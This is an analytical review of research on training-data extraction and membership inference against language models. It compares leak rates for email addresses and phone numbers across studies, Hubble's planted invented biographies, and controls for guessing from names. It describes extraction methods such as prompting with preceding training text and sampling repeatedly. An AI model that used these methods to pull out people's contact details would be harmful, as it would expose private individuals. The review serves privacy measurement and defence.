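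Extraction recovered about 1 in 600 of the addresses that occur once, compared with more than 1 in 4 of those that occur at least 50 times. The rate hardly changes between one and five occurrences, and most of the increase comes above 13 occurrences. Addresses that occur at least 14 times make up a fifth of the ground truth and 83% of the recoveries, so the overall rate of 2.1% would be different for a collection with less repetition.

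These rates pool all the runs, counting an address as recovered if any model produced it after any prompt. None of them, including the 26.9% for much-repeated addresses, is the leak rate of a single model. GPT-J's most productive kind of prompt yielded an average of 413 addresses per run, about 0.5% of the ground truth. Pooling also mixes GPT-J with models that leaked almost nothing. The table is good evidence that repetition greatly affects whether an address leaks, but all seven models are small and old by current standards.

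The rates in the top row are also uncertain. With only three recoveries, a 95% interval for the email rate runs from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 200. The rate for phone numbers that occur once is about eight times as high, but some of the eight phone matches may be luck. Phone numbers within an office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possible endings. A model that had learned those six digits and wrote many numbers starting with them would match some real ones by chance.

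Carlini and colleagues had seen a similar effect of repetition in GPT-2. They found a training document that listed Reddit links, some many times, and prompted the model with the part the links share. In 10,000 attempts, the largest version of GPT-2 produced every link they checked that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. Because GPT-2's training made about twelve passes through the data, 33 occurrences meant roughly 400 exposures.

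### Completing the text before a detail

A tester can make extraction easier by prompting the model with the exact text that comes before a detail in the training data. Subramani and colleagues did this with details from the Pile. They ran pattern-matching software over the whole dataset, randomly sampled the strings it flagged in each of five categories of source, and checked the sample by hand. This left 483 genuine email addresses, US or Canadian phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet.

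Six Pythia models received up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each contact detail and generated the continuation by greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Pythia-6.9B completed 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest model, Pythia-160M, completed 2.7%.

The 13.6% combines very different rates. Judging by the percentages that Subramani and colleagues report for each type, Pythia-6.9B completed 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. For a phone number like Wenna's, the relevant rate is therefore about 4%. The rate for email addresses rose with model size to 19.6% at 2.8 billion weights and was the same at 6.9 billion. The rate for phone numbers showed no clear trend, but there were too few hits to reveal one.

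Subramani and colleagues also give partial credit with a measure they call ParrotScore:

ParrotScore = 1 − d / |s|

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the true string s, and |s| is the length of s. Given only ten tokens of preceding text, Pythia-6.9B had an average ParrotScore of 0.34, which the paper treats as a sign of severe risk. But an answer can score high without revealing anything. If the true address is paul@example.com and the model writes anna@example.com, the answer needs four edits, the true address has 16 characters, and the score is 0.75. The exact completions are stronger evidence than the average score, which would be easier to interpret next to the average for unrelated addresses.

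Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with longer prompts in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from the part of the Pile made up of ordinary web pages, and prompted models with the 200 tokens that preceded each one. GPT-J completed 726 of the addresses (15.5%) and 495 of the phone numbers (16.5%).

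GPT-J completed phone numbers about as often as email addresses, while Pythia-6.9B completed them far less often. The two tests used different models, text sources and prompt lengths, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. Nazare and colleagues say that phone numbers leak least and Twitter handles most, but their ranking uses raw counts, which depend on how many items of each type they tested, including 9,005 handles. As a share of the items tested, phone numbers leaked most in five of their seven models.

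### Text that occurs only once

The Enron results suggest that a model rarely reproduces a detail that appears only once in its training data, but other tests on such text have found much higher rates. Al Sahili and colleagues used 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile. They gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage, generated 20 candidate continuations and kept the most probable one. It matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 50.8% of passages with GPT-Neo 1.3B and 70.6% with GPT-J.

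These passages come from a data extraction competition, whose organizers chose them to be fairly easy to extract. They can also contain any kind of text, so a model that completes one may have reproduced only a standard notice with no information about any person.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that memorization after a single exposure is mostly an illusion. They found that 94% of the passages Pythia-6.9B had memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They then read the remaining 6%:

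| Type of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Sequence with a regular pattern, such as ascending numbers | 17% |
| Combination of frequent patterns | 8% |

In these cases, either an exact search had missed some copies of the passage, or a version of the model saved before training reached the passage could already complete it.

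They also tested single exposures directly. They took partly trained Pythia models, inserted a passage published after the Pile's cutoff into the training data once, and continued training. At its best, the 6.9B model could reproduce a run of about 12 tokens from the passage. When they shuffled the passage's tokens to make it unpredictable, the run was about 5. The 12-token result came from batches of 128 examples. Larger batches gave shorter runs, and EleutherAI had trained Pythia on batches of 1,024.

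But a phone number is short, at about five to a dozen tokens depending on how the model splits digits. Its digits are also unpredictable, so the shuffled passages are the closer comparison. Judging by the experiment, models of this size are unlikely to learn Wenna's number from one exposure, though the margin is smaller than for a whole paragraph.

Counting exposures by exact search also misses near-copies and general patterns, from which a model can learn a passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The researchers chose 1,000 passages that the model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new version. The new version could still complete a significant fraction of them. For phone numbers, ignoring spaces and punctuation solves part of the problem, and Makhlouf and colleagues compared only the digits.

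A single exposure matters more in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of text. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 16,500 Enron emails. Given the preceding text, Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared once, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B completed 44.8%. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Some of the emails may already have been in the models' earlier training data, and there is no rate for numbers left out of the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many the models would have completed without it. The result is relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence, but it is much weaker evidence about a web page among the billions used to train a model from scratch.

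### Why the rates differ so widely

The rates in these tests range from 2% to 71%, and most of the variation comes from the design.

| Test | Prompt | Items tested | What counts as a hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhlouf and colleagues, seven models pooled | Headers, inviting sentences or email openings | All 86,689 Enron addresses in the ground truth | Address appears in any of 63 runs | 2.1% |
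| Huang and colleagues, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 200 preceding tokens | 3,238 addresses in the Enron emails, none of them Enron's own | First address in the greedy output is correct | 8.8% |
| Subramani and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 483 details of three types from the whole Pile | Greedy output is correct | 13.6% |
| Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J | 200 preceding tokens | 4,695 addresses from web pages | Most probable output is correct | 15.5% |
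| Al Sahili and colleagues, GPT-J | 50 preceding tokens | 1,000 passages chosen to be fairly easy | Best of 20 candidates matches all 50 tokens | 70.6% |

A model completes a detail more often when the prompt contains more of the original text. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-Neo completed 5.5% of the details when given the 50 preceding tokens and 8.8% when given 200. The exact wording matters too. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the preceding text in English, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses. Carlini and colleagues had extracted 273 memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text, but none of those snippets reliably produced the same passage again. GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of the passages when given all the text that came before the memorized part.

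Prompting a model with the original wording from its training data is a good way to find out whether it has memorized a contact detail, but the completion rates overstate how much a stranger without that wording could extract.

Makhlouf and colleagues count each address once, however often the Pile contains it. Subramani and colleagues sampled individual occurrences, so an address on a thousand pages had a thousand times as many chances of being chosen as an address on one page from the same category of source. Their 13.6% is therefore closer to the share of occurrences that a model can complete than to the share of people whose details it can complete.

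**The definition of a hit.** Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so it misses any detail that is the model's second choice. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, instead calculate the probability that the model produces the correct text s after a prompt c:

p(s | c) = p(s₁ | c) · p(s₂ | c, s₁) · … · p(sₙ | c, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

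This requires access to the model's probabilities but no sampling. In one of their examples, Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly as printed with a probability of about 0.14. A greedy test records a failure because another continuation is slightly more probable.

Suppose a model prompted with the choir's page has a 2% chance of giving Wenna's real number and a 5% chance of giving a wrong number. The greedy test finds no leak. But the real number has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100 random samples, so the greedy test understates what the model can disclose. Counting any hit in 100 samples, however, overstates how useful the disclosure is, because a stranger would still have to work out which of the many numbers was hers.

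Cooper and colleagues also count near-copies, which raises the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Counting near-copies makes sense for long passages, where a changed comma hardly matters, but not for phone numbers, where one wrong digit reaches somebody else.

### Larger and newer models

Outsiders can't search the training data of most current models, because the developers don't publish it. OLMo's developers do publish their training corpus, Dolma, but Subramani and colleagues note that the developers filtered and anonymized personal information in it, which makes it less useful for studying extraction. Researchers therefore keep using models trained on the Pile.

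Nazare and colleagues also tried their prompts on newer models. Llama 3.2 3B completed 7.0% of the email addresses and 12.9% of the phone numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B completed 7.0% and 9.5%. The details are real, but neither developer has confirmed that it trained on these pages, so the matches are not verified extractions in the strict sense. Some may be guesses from a name or organization in the prompt. The rates are lower than GPT-J's, which could mean that these models memorized less or that they were not trained on some of the pages.

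For large commercial models, the main evidence comes from the developers. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) both compare model outputs with the training data and report much less memorization than in earlier models. Google then scanned the memorized outputs with software that detects personal information and found none. This result is more convincing because the software uses broad rules that tend to flag too much.

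How much weight a finding of no personal details deserves also depends on how many memorized outputs were searched. Suppose a developer tested a million passages and the model completed 1 in 10,000. If none of those 100 memorized passages contained personal details, the true share could still be up to about 3%. That range includes the result of Carlini and colleagues' test of GPT-2, in which 2.6% of the memorized passages contained private individuals' contact details.

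*VaultGemma* (2025) gives more detail on the method Google used for Gemma 3. The testers draw about a million samples from across the training data, prompt the model with 50 tokens from each and compare its output with the next 50. The test detected no memorization in VaultGemma, a version of Gemma that Google trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. But because the limit applies to each example separately, a phone number that appears in hundreds of directories would have less protection.

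An exact match of 50 tokens is also a strict standard for contact details. If a model gave Wenna's number correctly but changed a word in the sentence after it, the passage would not count as exactly memorized.

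## Planting invented people in the training data

Models reproduced much-repeated Enron addresses far more often than rare ones, but that doesn't prove repetition was the reason. An employee whose address occurs hundreds of times probably wrote a lot of email, used a signature with a fixed layout and often corresponded with the same colleagues. Any of these could make the address easier for a model to learn. Web pages have the same problem. When three hundred directories copy a phone number, they print it in a similar short format next to a name and a trade, while Wenna's number comes at the end of an ordinary sentence.

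Researchers can separate these explanations by inventing people, choosing at random how many times each person's details appear in the training data, and training a model on that data. On average, the people with 64 copies then differ from the people with none only in the number of copies. If Y is 1 when the model gives a correct detail about a person and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of k copies is:

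effect(k) = mean of Y for people with k copies − mean of Y for people with 0 copies

The model's average accuracy on invented people with no copies in the training data shows how often it guesses correctly. Subtracting this average from its accuracy on the other invented people removes the correct guesses.

Inventing people also gives researchers complete ground truth, because they wrote the facts, and lets them publish everything without exposing a real person. The main drawback is the cost of training a language model from scratch, which is why most earlier experiments of this kind used small models.

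### The Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a larger scale in *Hubble*, which is also the name of their models. The main set has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion weights and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each combination of sizes has a standard model, trained on web text alone, and a perturbed model, trained on the same text with other material inserted. The project used about 200,000 GPU hours.

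The inserted material includes biographies of invented people, along with book passages, chat logs and benchmark questions. To write a biography, a program drew a nationality and an occupation from YAGO, a public database of facts. It then drew a name, birthplace and university that matched the nationality, and added a random birth date, email address and 32-character identifier. Each biography states nine attributes, including the name, in seven short sentences that always come in the same order.

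Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each biography to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Each copy went into the training data as a separate document, at a random point between two web pages. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models trained on them did about as well as the standard models on general benchmarks.

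Some of the people in the inserted texts are real, because Wei and colleagues also used the opening sentences of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the people who brought the cases. These records were already public, but the argument that the method exposes nobody applies only to the invented biographies.

### From nearly everything known to the name alone

Wei and colleagues used four kinds of prompt, which differ in how much the tester already knows. The table shows an example of each for the university of Dora Sloan, one of the invented people.

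| What the tester supplies | How the prompt looks |
|---|---|
| Everything except the university | The whole biography with a gap for the university |
| Everything that comes before it | Her name, nationality and birthplace, then "Dora is an alumni of" |
| Name and nationality | "Dora Sloan is from the United States. Dora is an alumni of" |
| Name only | "Dora Sloan is an alumni of" |

They scored the answers in two ways. In the choice test, the program put each of ten candidates (15 for email addresses) into the sentence and chose the one that made the text most probable, so random guessing would be right about one time in ten. In the generation test, the model had to write the answer itself. The prompt with a gap works only as a choice test, because these models write from left to right and cannot use the text after the gap to fill it.

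When the tester supplied the most context, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly 100% of the time with only 16 copies. Its accuracy was significantly lower when the tester supplied only the name, and it did worse when it had to generate an answer than when it had to choose one. So 16 copies were enough for the model to retain most of the details, but a stranger who knew only the name would have had much less success extracting them. Huang, Shao and Chang found a similar gap with real email addresses.

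Some of this gap comes from the form of the prompt. In the training data, the sentence about Dora's university always followed the one about her birthplace and began with her first name alone. The name-only prompt matches neither pattern. With the shorter prompts, accuracy also tended to fall for details that came later in the biography, where the mismatch is greater. The name-only result therefore better indicates what a stranger could extract from the model than how much information its weights store.

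The results also differed by attribute:

- **Identifier.** This is the closest thing in the biographies to a phone number, since nothing else about a person gives it away. The models could write it when given the whole biography up to that point, but not when given only the name. They continued with a generic statement instead. A better prompt might have worked, and Wei and colleagues describe all their results as lower bounds.
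- **Email address.** The models could write addresses with high accuracy after every kind of prompt. Dora's address is her first name at a common email provider, so the models may have constructed some of these. The choice test is better evidence of memory, because the false candidates closely resembled the true address. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly for 86% of the most-repeated biographies.
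- **Occupation.** Given the name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even with many copies. With the same prompt, their choices for the other attributes were nearly perfect at high copy counts.

A model can retain one fact from a document but fail to produce another from it. An average over all attributes would hide the difference between revealing an occupation and revealing an identifier, which matters a great deal to the person concerned.

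The standard models never trained on the biographies but could sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name alone. The perturbed models had also learned the template from other people's biographies, so they assigned higher probability even to biographies with no copies in their training data. The fairest baseline is therefore the zero-copy group in the same perturbed model, because a comparison with the standard model would mix memory of a person with familiarity with the template.

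Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs under random usernames. Each user had a written profile, such as a dancer with long hair, which never appeared in the training data. The models did little better than chance at choosing a user's profile from ten options. Their best result at choosing the username that matched a profile was 34%, for logs with 64 copies. That is well above the 10% expected from chance, but it probably overstates the typical success rate because it is the highest of many results from different models, prompts and copy counts.

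### Corpus size and timing

When Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into five times as much web text, the 8-billion-weight model needed more copies to reach the same level of memorization on nearly every test, an effect they call dilution. A biography with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 training updates in the shorter run and about once every 15,000 in the longer one, so the model had more time between copies to lose what it had learned.

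Wei and colleagues recommend dilution to reduce memorization, but their experiment kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew. A developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably also collect more directories that list Wenna's number, so her share of the corpus may hardly change. Developers also tend to enlarge the model along with the corpus, which increases memorization. At the same copy count and corpus size, the 8-billion-weight model memorized more than the 1-billion-weight model on every kind of inserted text.

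To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. When they came in the last quarter, it retained more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. The copies were equally close together in both quarters, so their position in the run must matter. Putting them closer together than in the spread-out run might also help the model learn them.

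Across versions of these models saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were coming in, peaked when they stopped and then declined. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training. Developers would then need to know which pages are sensitive, and a page like the choir's looks much like any other.

Random insertion can also show whether fame affects memorization when the number of copies is the same. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones, because other web pages discuss the popular books. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. If this also holds for people, a fact about a film star would be easier to extract mainly because it appears more often. But books are an imperfect stand-in for people,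 and related text might help a much larger model more.

These results don't give a universal number of copies at which a fact becomes extractable. In Lu and Zhang's experiment with invented biographies, recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. When they simulated training with less precise 4-bit arithmetic, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary text was only about 2% higher. Their models were tiny, with fewer than 100 million weights, but the experiment shows that two models can predict ordinary text almost equally well and differ much more in how many exposures they need to learn rare facts.

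*Train Once, Answer All* set a target for how well a model should know facts about invented entities, rather than fixing the number of copies. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. The finished model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly. This method can find how much exposure a particular model needs, but it doesn't allow a simple comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the exposure depends on the model's progress.

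### Exact copies and reworded ones

Real facts often appear in different words on different pages. To imitate this, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each biography as many times as it had copies. A program checked that every rewrite still contained all the attributes. The researchers then trained two new models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on the rewrites.

When the prompt supplied everything except one detail, the 8-billion-weight model trained on exact copies chose correctly 100% of the time, and the one trained on rewrites 89%. When the prompt supplied only the name, the model trained on rewrites was more accurate at high copy counts. The smaller model didn't show this advantage, and the generation test extracted nothing from the version trained on rewrites.

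A likely explanation is that a model trained on identical copies learns to continue one particular text, while varied wording makes it more likely to connect the fact with the name. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites related evidence that a model's ability to repeat a text word for word doesn't necessarily predict whether someone can extract the information in it by asking questions.

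This matters for someone like Wenna, whose trade appears in a few dozen differently worded newspaper articles, while her number might appear in three hundred directories in nearly identical lines. A test that asks the model to complete training text could then show that her number is at greater risk of being revealed, while a test that starts from her name could show that her trade is. An exposure count that treats exact copies and rewordings as equal would predict neither result well.

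### Detecting that a person was in the data

Biographies were included in Hubble's training data or left out at random, so researchers can also use them to test membership inference without systematic differences in date or composition between the included and excluded texts. Such differences spoiled earlier benchmarks.

The table shows how well the simplest method, which compares the average probability of each biography's tokens, separated biographies with copies from those without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

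| Copies | Perturbed, 1 billion weights | Perturbed, 8 billion weights | Standard, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The standard model trained on none of the biographies, and its scores are close to 0.5 as expected, which confirms that the groups had no telltale differences. For the larger perturbed model, the best of the four methods that Wei and colleagues tried reached only 0.57 with one copy of each biography. A person whose details appeared once could not use these methods to find out whether the model had trained on them.

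The biographies may be easier to detect than most text about real people. With 16 copies, the same method scored 0.90 on biographies but only 0.73 on passages from obscure books. One possible reason is that the biographies, unlike a newspaper paragraph about Wenna, contain a random identifier, to which a model assigns extremely low probability if it hasn't trained on it.

### When one person's data affects another's

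The comparison between groups works best if one person's copies don't change what the model reveals about someone else. Wei and colleagues checked part of this by training three models, each with only one category of inserted text: copyright, privacy or benchmark questions. The results matched those of the model trained with all three. *Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments in one training run and also found negligible interactions between them. Neither check shows whether one biography affects another.

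There is evidence that this happens with email addresses. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted real addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on that text. They then gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted how many of the addresses it produced.

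The researchers made ten versions of the training data, with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. Each version contained all the addresses in the smaller ones. When output was sampled at random, the model trained on half the addresses leaked 57 of them, and the model trained on the full set leaked 283. Some increase was inevitable because there were more addresses to leak. But the model trained on the full set also leaked up to about 7.5 times as many of the addresses in the smallest version as the model trained on that version alone.

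In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding addresses to the training data increased the leakage of addresses already in it. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the comparisons as independent, although they come from ten overlapping datasets. The cause is also uncertain, since a model trained on more addresses may simply write more addresses after any prompt, which would raise the chance of producing each one without strengthening its link to a person's name.

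Removing people can expose others too. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model leaked addresses that the previous one had not. The prompts stopped producing more addresses only after four rounds. The newly leaked addresses had already been unusually likely under the first model, so they were probably close to leaking from the start. Five models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the result.

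An email address can also start to leak well after the model trained on it. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases where a later stage of fine-tuning made an earlier address extractable. When they removed later text containing names from those addresses and repeated that stage, all but 10 of the 177 stopped leaking. By the same logic, training on another Wenna's email address could make Wenna Tarbrook's easier to extract. A detail that a model seems to have forgotten may also become extractable after more training.

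Hubble reports a different side effect. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on half of the biographies that had 256 copies in the training data, and all three also damaged the model's memory of the other half. This is less worrying for privacy than a new leak, but it shows that the methods could not remove selected people without affecting others like them.

A developer who deletes one person's details should therefore also test what the model reveals about other people. When researchers insert biographies at random, the measured effect of 16 copies of one biography may depend on how many similar ones the model trained on. The ripple experiments used fine-tuning, where each example has more influence, so the interference in Hubble may be much smaller.

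### Templates, invented names and scale

The biographies are much tidier than most writing about ordinary people. *FictionalQA* (2025) criticizes template-based biographies as artificial and formulaic, and instead offers invented facts in documents that imitate several styles of web page. Hubble's rewritten biographies vary the wording, but each still lists all of a person's details in one place. Wenna's trade, town and phone number, however, are on different pages, some of which give only her first name. Facts scattered like this may be harder for a model to connect.

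Invented people also have no past on the web. Nothing outside the biography connects Dora Sloan with her supposed university, whereas a real person's details often appear near the names of relatives, employers and neighbours. This could make real details easier to recall. An invented name may also belong to several real people, whose details the model may recall instead of the invented ones. Deleting documents that overlap with a biography doesn't remove these namesakes from the training data.

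The largest uncertainty is scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in Hubble's larger corpus. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. But commercial models can have far more weights than Hubble's, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies, so the real threshold could be much lower.

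## Separating memory from guessing

Hubble measured how often a model guessed correctly by testing it on invented people who were not in its training data. A study of real people needs a similar group, which the tester has to find, because a model can also guess correctly about real people who were not in its training data. "Wenna" sounds like a woman's name, so a model would probably get her sex right. "Tarbrook" looks English, which suggests her native language. If the prompt also names an employer whose email addresses all follow one pattern, the model can construct her address. None of these answers would show that the model links anything to Wenna in particular.

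A cue is anything in the prompt that reveals part of the answer. The guessing baseline is the accuracy a model can reach without having memorized anything about the person, by giving common answers or guessing from the name alone.

### How much a name gives away

In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) asked models for the race of American voters. The samples had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so always giving the same answer would have been right 25% of the time. Given only full names, Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the self-reported race of 82.8% of Florida voters. A privacy test that asked about people's ethnicity could therefore show high accuracy even if the model had memorized nothing about them.

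Email addresses can be just as easy to guess. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the names of people in the Enron emails, each with five example addresses from the same domain. The largest version got 37.1% of the addresses right. A simple program that copied the most common pattern in the examples, such as an initial followed by a surname, got 46.9% right. The program had no training data, so the model's 37.1% is not in itself evidence that it had memorized the addresses.

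### Cue overlap

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, propose counting a correct answer as memorized only if the prompt did not already give most of it away. They measure this with the longest common substring (LCS), the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both the prompt p and the answer s:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here |s| is the length of the answer, so the overlap c runs from 0 to 1. Before comparing the two texts, a program converts them to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers it keeps only the digits. It splits an email address at the @ sign, drops the ending, such as ".com", and averages the overlaps of the two parts, weighted by their lengths.

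Suppose Wenna's address is wenna.tarbrook@example.com and the prompt is "name: Wenna Tarbrook, email:", which follows one of the paper's templates. The prompt becomes "namewennatarbrookemail".

| Part of the address | After normalization | Length | Longest run shared with the prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the @ | wennatarbrook | 13 | wennatarbrook (13) | 1.00 |
| Domain | example | 7 | am (2) | 0.29 |
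| Whole address | | 20 | | (13 + 2) / 20 = 0.75 |

If her address were pianolady62@example.com, the part before the @ would share only single letters with the prompt, and the overlap would be (1 + 2) / 18 = 0.17. A model that produced this address could hardly have built it from her name.

The "am" in "example" matches part of the word "name" by accident. Accidental matches can be large. "Gmail" shares four of its five letters with the word "email" in the prompt, so a Gmail address made from Wenna's full name would have an overlap of 17/18, or 0.94.

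The tester then chooses a threshold τ and calculates the hit rate only for probes with less overlap than that:

HR(τ) = correct answers with c < τ / all probes with c < τ

If cues made no difference, this rate would stay about the same as τ fell.

The measure detects only shared characters, so it would miss the link between "Wenna" and "female", or between her name and an address that starts with her initials. High overlap also doesn't prove that an answer was a guess. If the training data contain wenna.tarbrook@example.com three hundred times, a model may well have memorized it, but a low threshold would still exclude her. Such a threshold would exclude many people, since more than half of the addresses in Huang and colleagues' dataset follow recognizable patterns.

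### Results in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three mGPT models, which were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. They took email addresses and phone numbers from this text and prompted each model with the 100 tokens that came before each address or number. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
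|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap when correct | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap when wrong | 0.50 | 0.18 |

For email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Nearly all the correct phone numbers had high overlap too. The prompt often contained a fax number or office extension that differed from the answer by only a digit or two. Half of the correct phone numbers were in French text, which had many such near-duplicates.

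A few answers had little overlap, including a Belarusian email address with none and an English phone number with 0.20. These are the best candidates for real memory, but there are only a few among roughly 100,000 probes. The test may have missed others, because the model generated only 15 tokens per prompt and a long address might not fit.

Prompts that supplied a name, sometimes with another contact detail, produced even less. Across six such prompts, the largest model gave 172 correct email addresses (a rate of 0.06%), 143 of them Gmail. The 12 correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and the digits of each were already in an email address in the prompt. The way Luo and colleagues selected people may have favoured guessable addresses, because they kept a passage with several names only if one clearly belonged to the email address, for example by matching the part before the @.

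Luo and colleagues also removed the cues by asking the models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers, without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of what it wrote in each case. They call this leakage negligible and note that the output often included generic addresses, such as ones starting with "info@". But the first test produced only 118 real phone numbers, far fewer than this one. Some of the numbers probably match by chance, and the paper doesn't estimate how many real numbers a program would produce by writing random digits in the right format.

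Eight membership inference methods did little better than chance at telling which passages containing email addresses were in the training data, with AUC scores mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the passages outside the training data, they flagged only 1.3% to 1.7% of the passages in it. This is only weak evidence that the model retained nothing, because such methods also failed on Hubble biographies that the models had demonstrably trained on once.

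The best evidence for Luo and colleagues' view comes from 16,826 comparable cases whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each overlap threshold, the models produced these addresses at almost the same rate as addresses they had trained on.

Huang and colleagues did find a difference. With the prompt that imitated a forwarded email, GPT-Neo gave 1.24% of the addresses in its training data and 0.19% of an equal number that were absent from it. Repetition may explain why the two studies disagree. The addresses that GPT-Neo got right with this prompt appeared a median of 20.5 times in the Enron emails, compared with 6 for the whole set. Luo and colleagues don't break their results down by exposure count. When they tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, the average overlap was 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones. This gap is smaller than in the mGPT results, so memory could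 account for more of the correct answers.

All these models are old and small by current standards, and larger models memorize more, so the near-zero rates may not apply to today's chatbots. There is also clear evidence that models memorize details that can't be guessed from a name. Hubble's models reproduced random 32-character identifiers when given the preceding text. The largest Pythia model that Subramani and colleagues tested completed about one in seven IP addresses, although the preceding text may sometimes have contained a similar address that helped it guess.

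### Controls for a study of names

Cue overlap helps little with facts such as occupation or native language, because the answer rarely shares letters with the person's name. Testers need other ways to measure how often a model would guess correctly.

The simplest way to guess is to give everyone the most common answer. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) does this by assuming that all residents of a census block belong to its majority race, which gives a precision of 75%. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared this approach with attacks on classifiers trained on tables of personal records. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four settings. A test that doesn't report how accurate this guess is could make a useless method look like a privacy threat.

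Testers can use invented names to measure how much a model can guess from a name. Invented names have no correct answers to check against, as in Staufer and Morehouse's comparison, but a tester can pair each real subject with an invented name of the same apparent sex and origin. The baseline is how often the model's answer for the invented name happens to fit the real subject. Dasanaike made new names by shuffling first names and surnames among voters of the same race. In North Carolina, Gemini answered correctly for 84.5% of the shuffled names and 82.0% of the real ones, so its accuracy didn't depend on recognizing individual voters.

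In a swapped-name control, the tester replaces Wenna's name with another subject's in the prompt that asks for her occupation. If the model still answers "piano tuner", the answer didn't depend on her name. The other subject should resemble Wenna in sex, apparent origin and region. Otherwise the swap also removes the cues in her name, and correct guesses from those cues will look like memory.

Swapping names doesn't work for email addresses. A model that builds addresses from names would almost never give Wenna's address under another name, so its guess would pass as memory. A method from Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, has the same limitation. They divide the probability of a text s after its own prompt p by its average probability after unrelated prompts q from the training data:

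P(s | p) / mean P(s | q)

A ratio near 1 means that the text is likely after almost any prompt. For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that would otherwise have counted as memorized were such common text. About 40% of the passages in the extraction competition dataset were also common text, although each occurs only once in the training data. The method identifies stock phrases well, but it would still count an address made from Wenna's name as memorized, because that address would be improbable after unrelated prompts.

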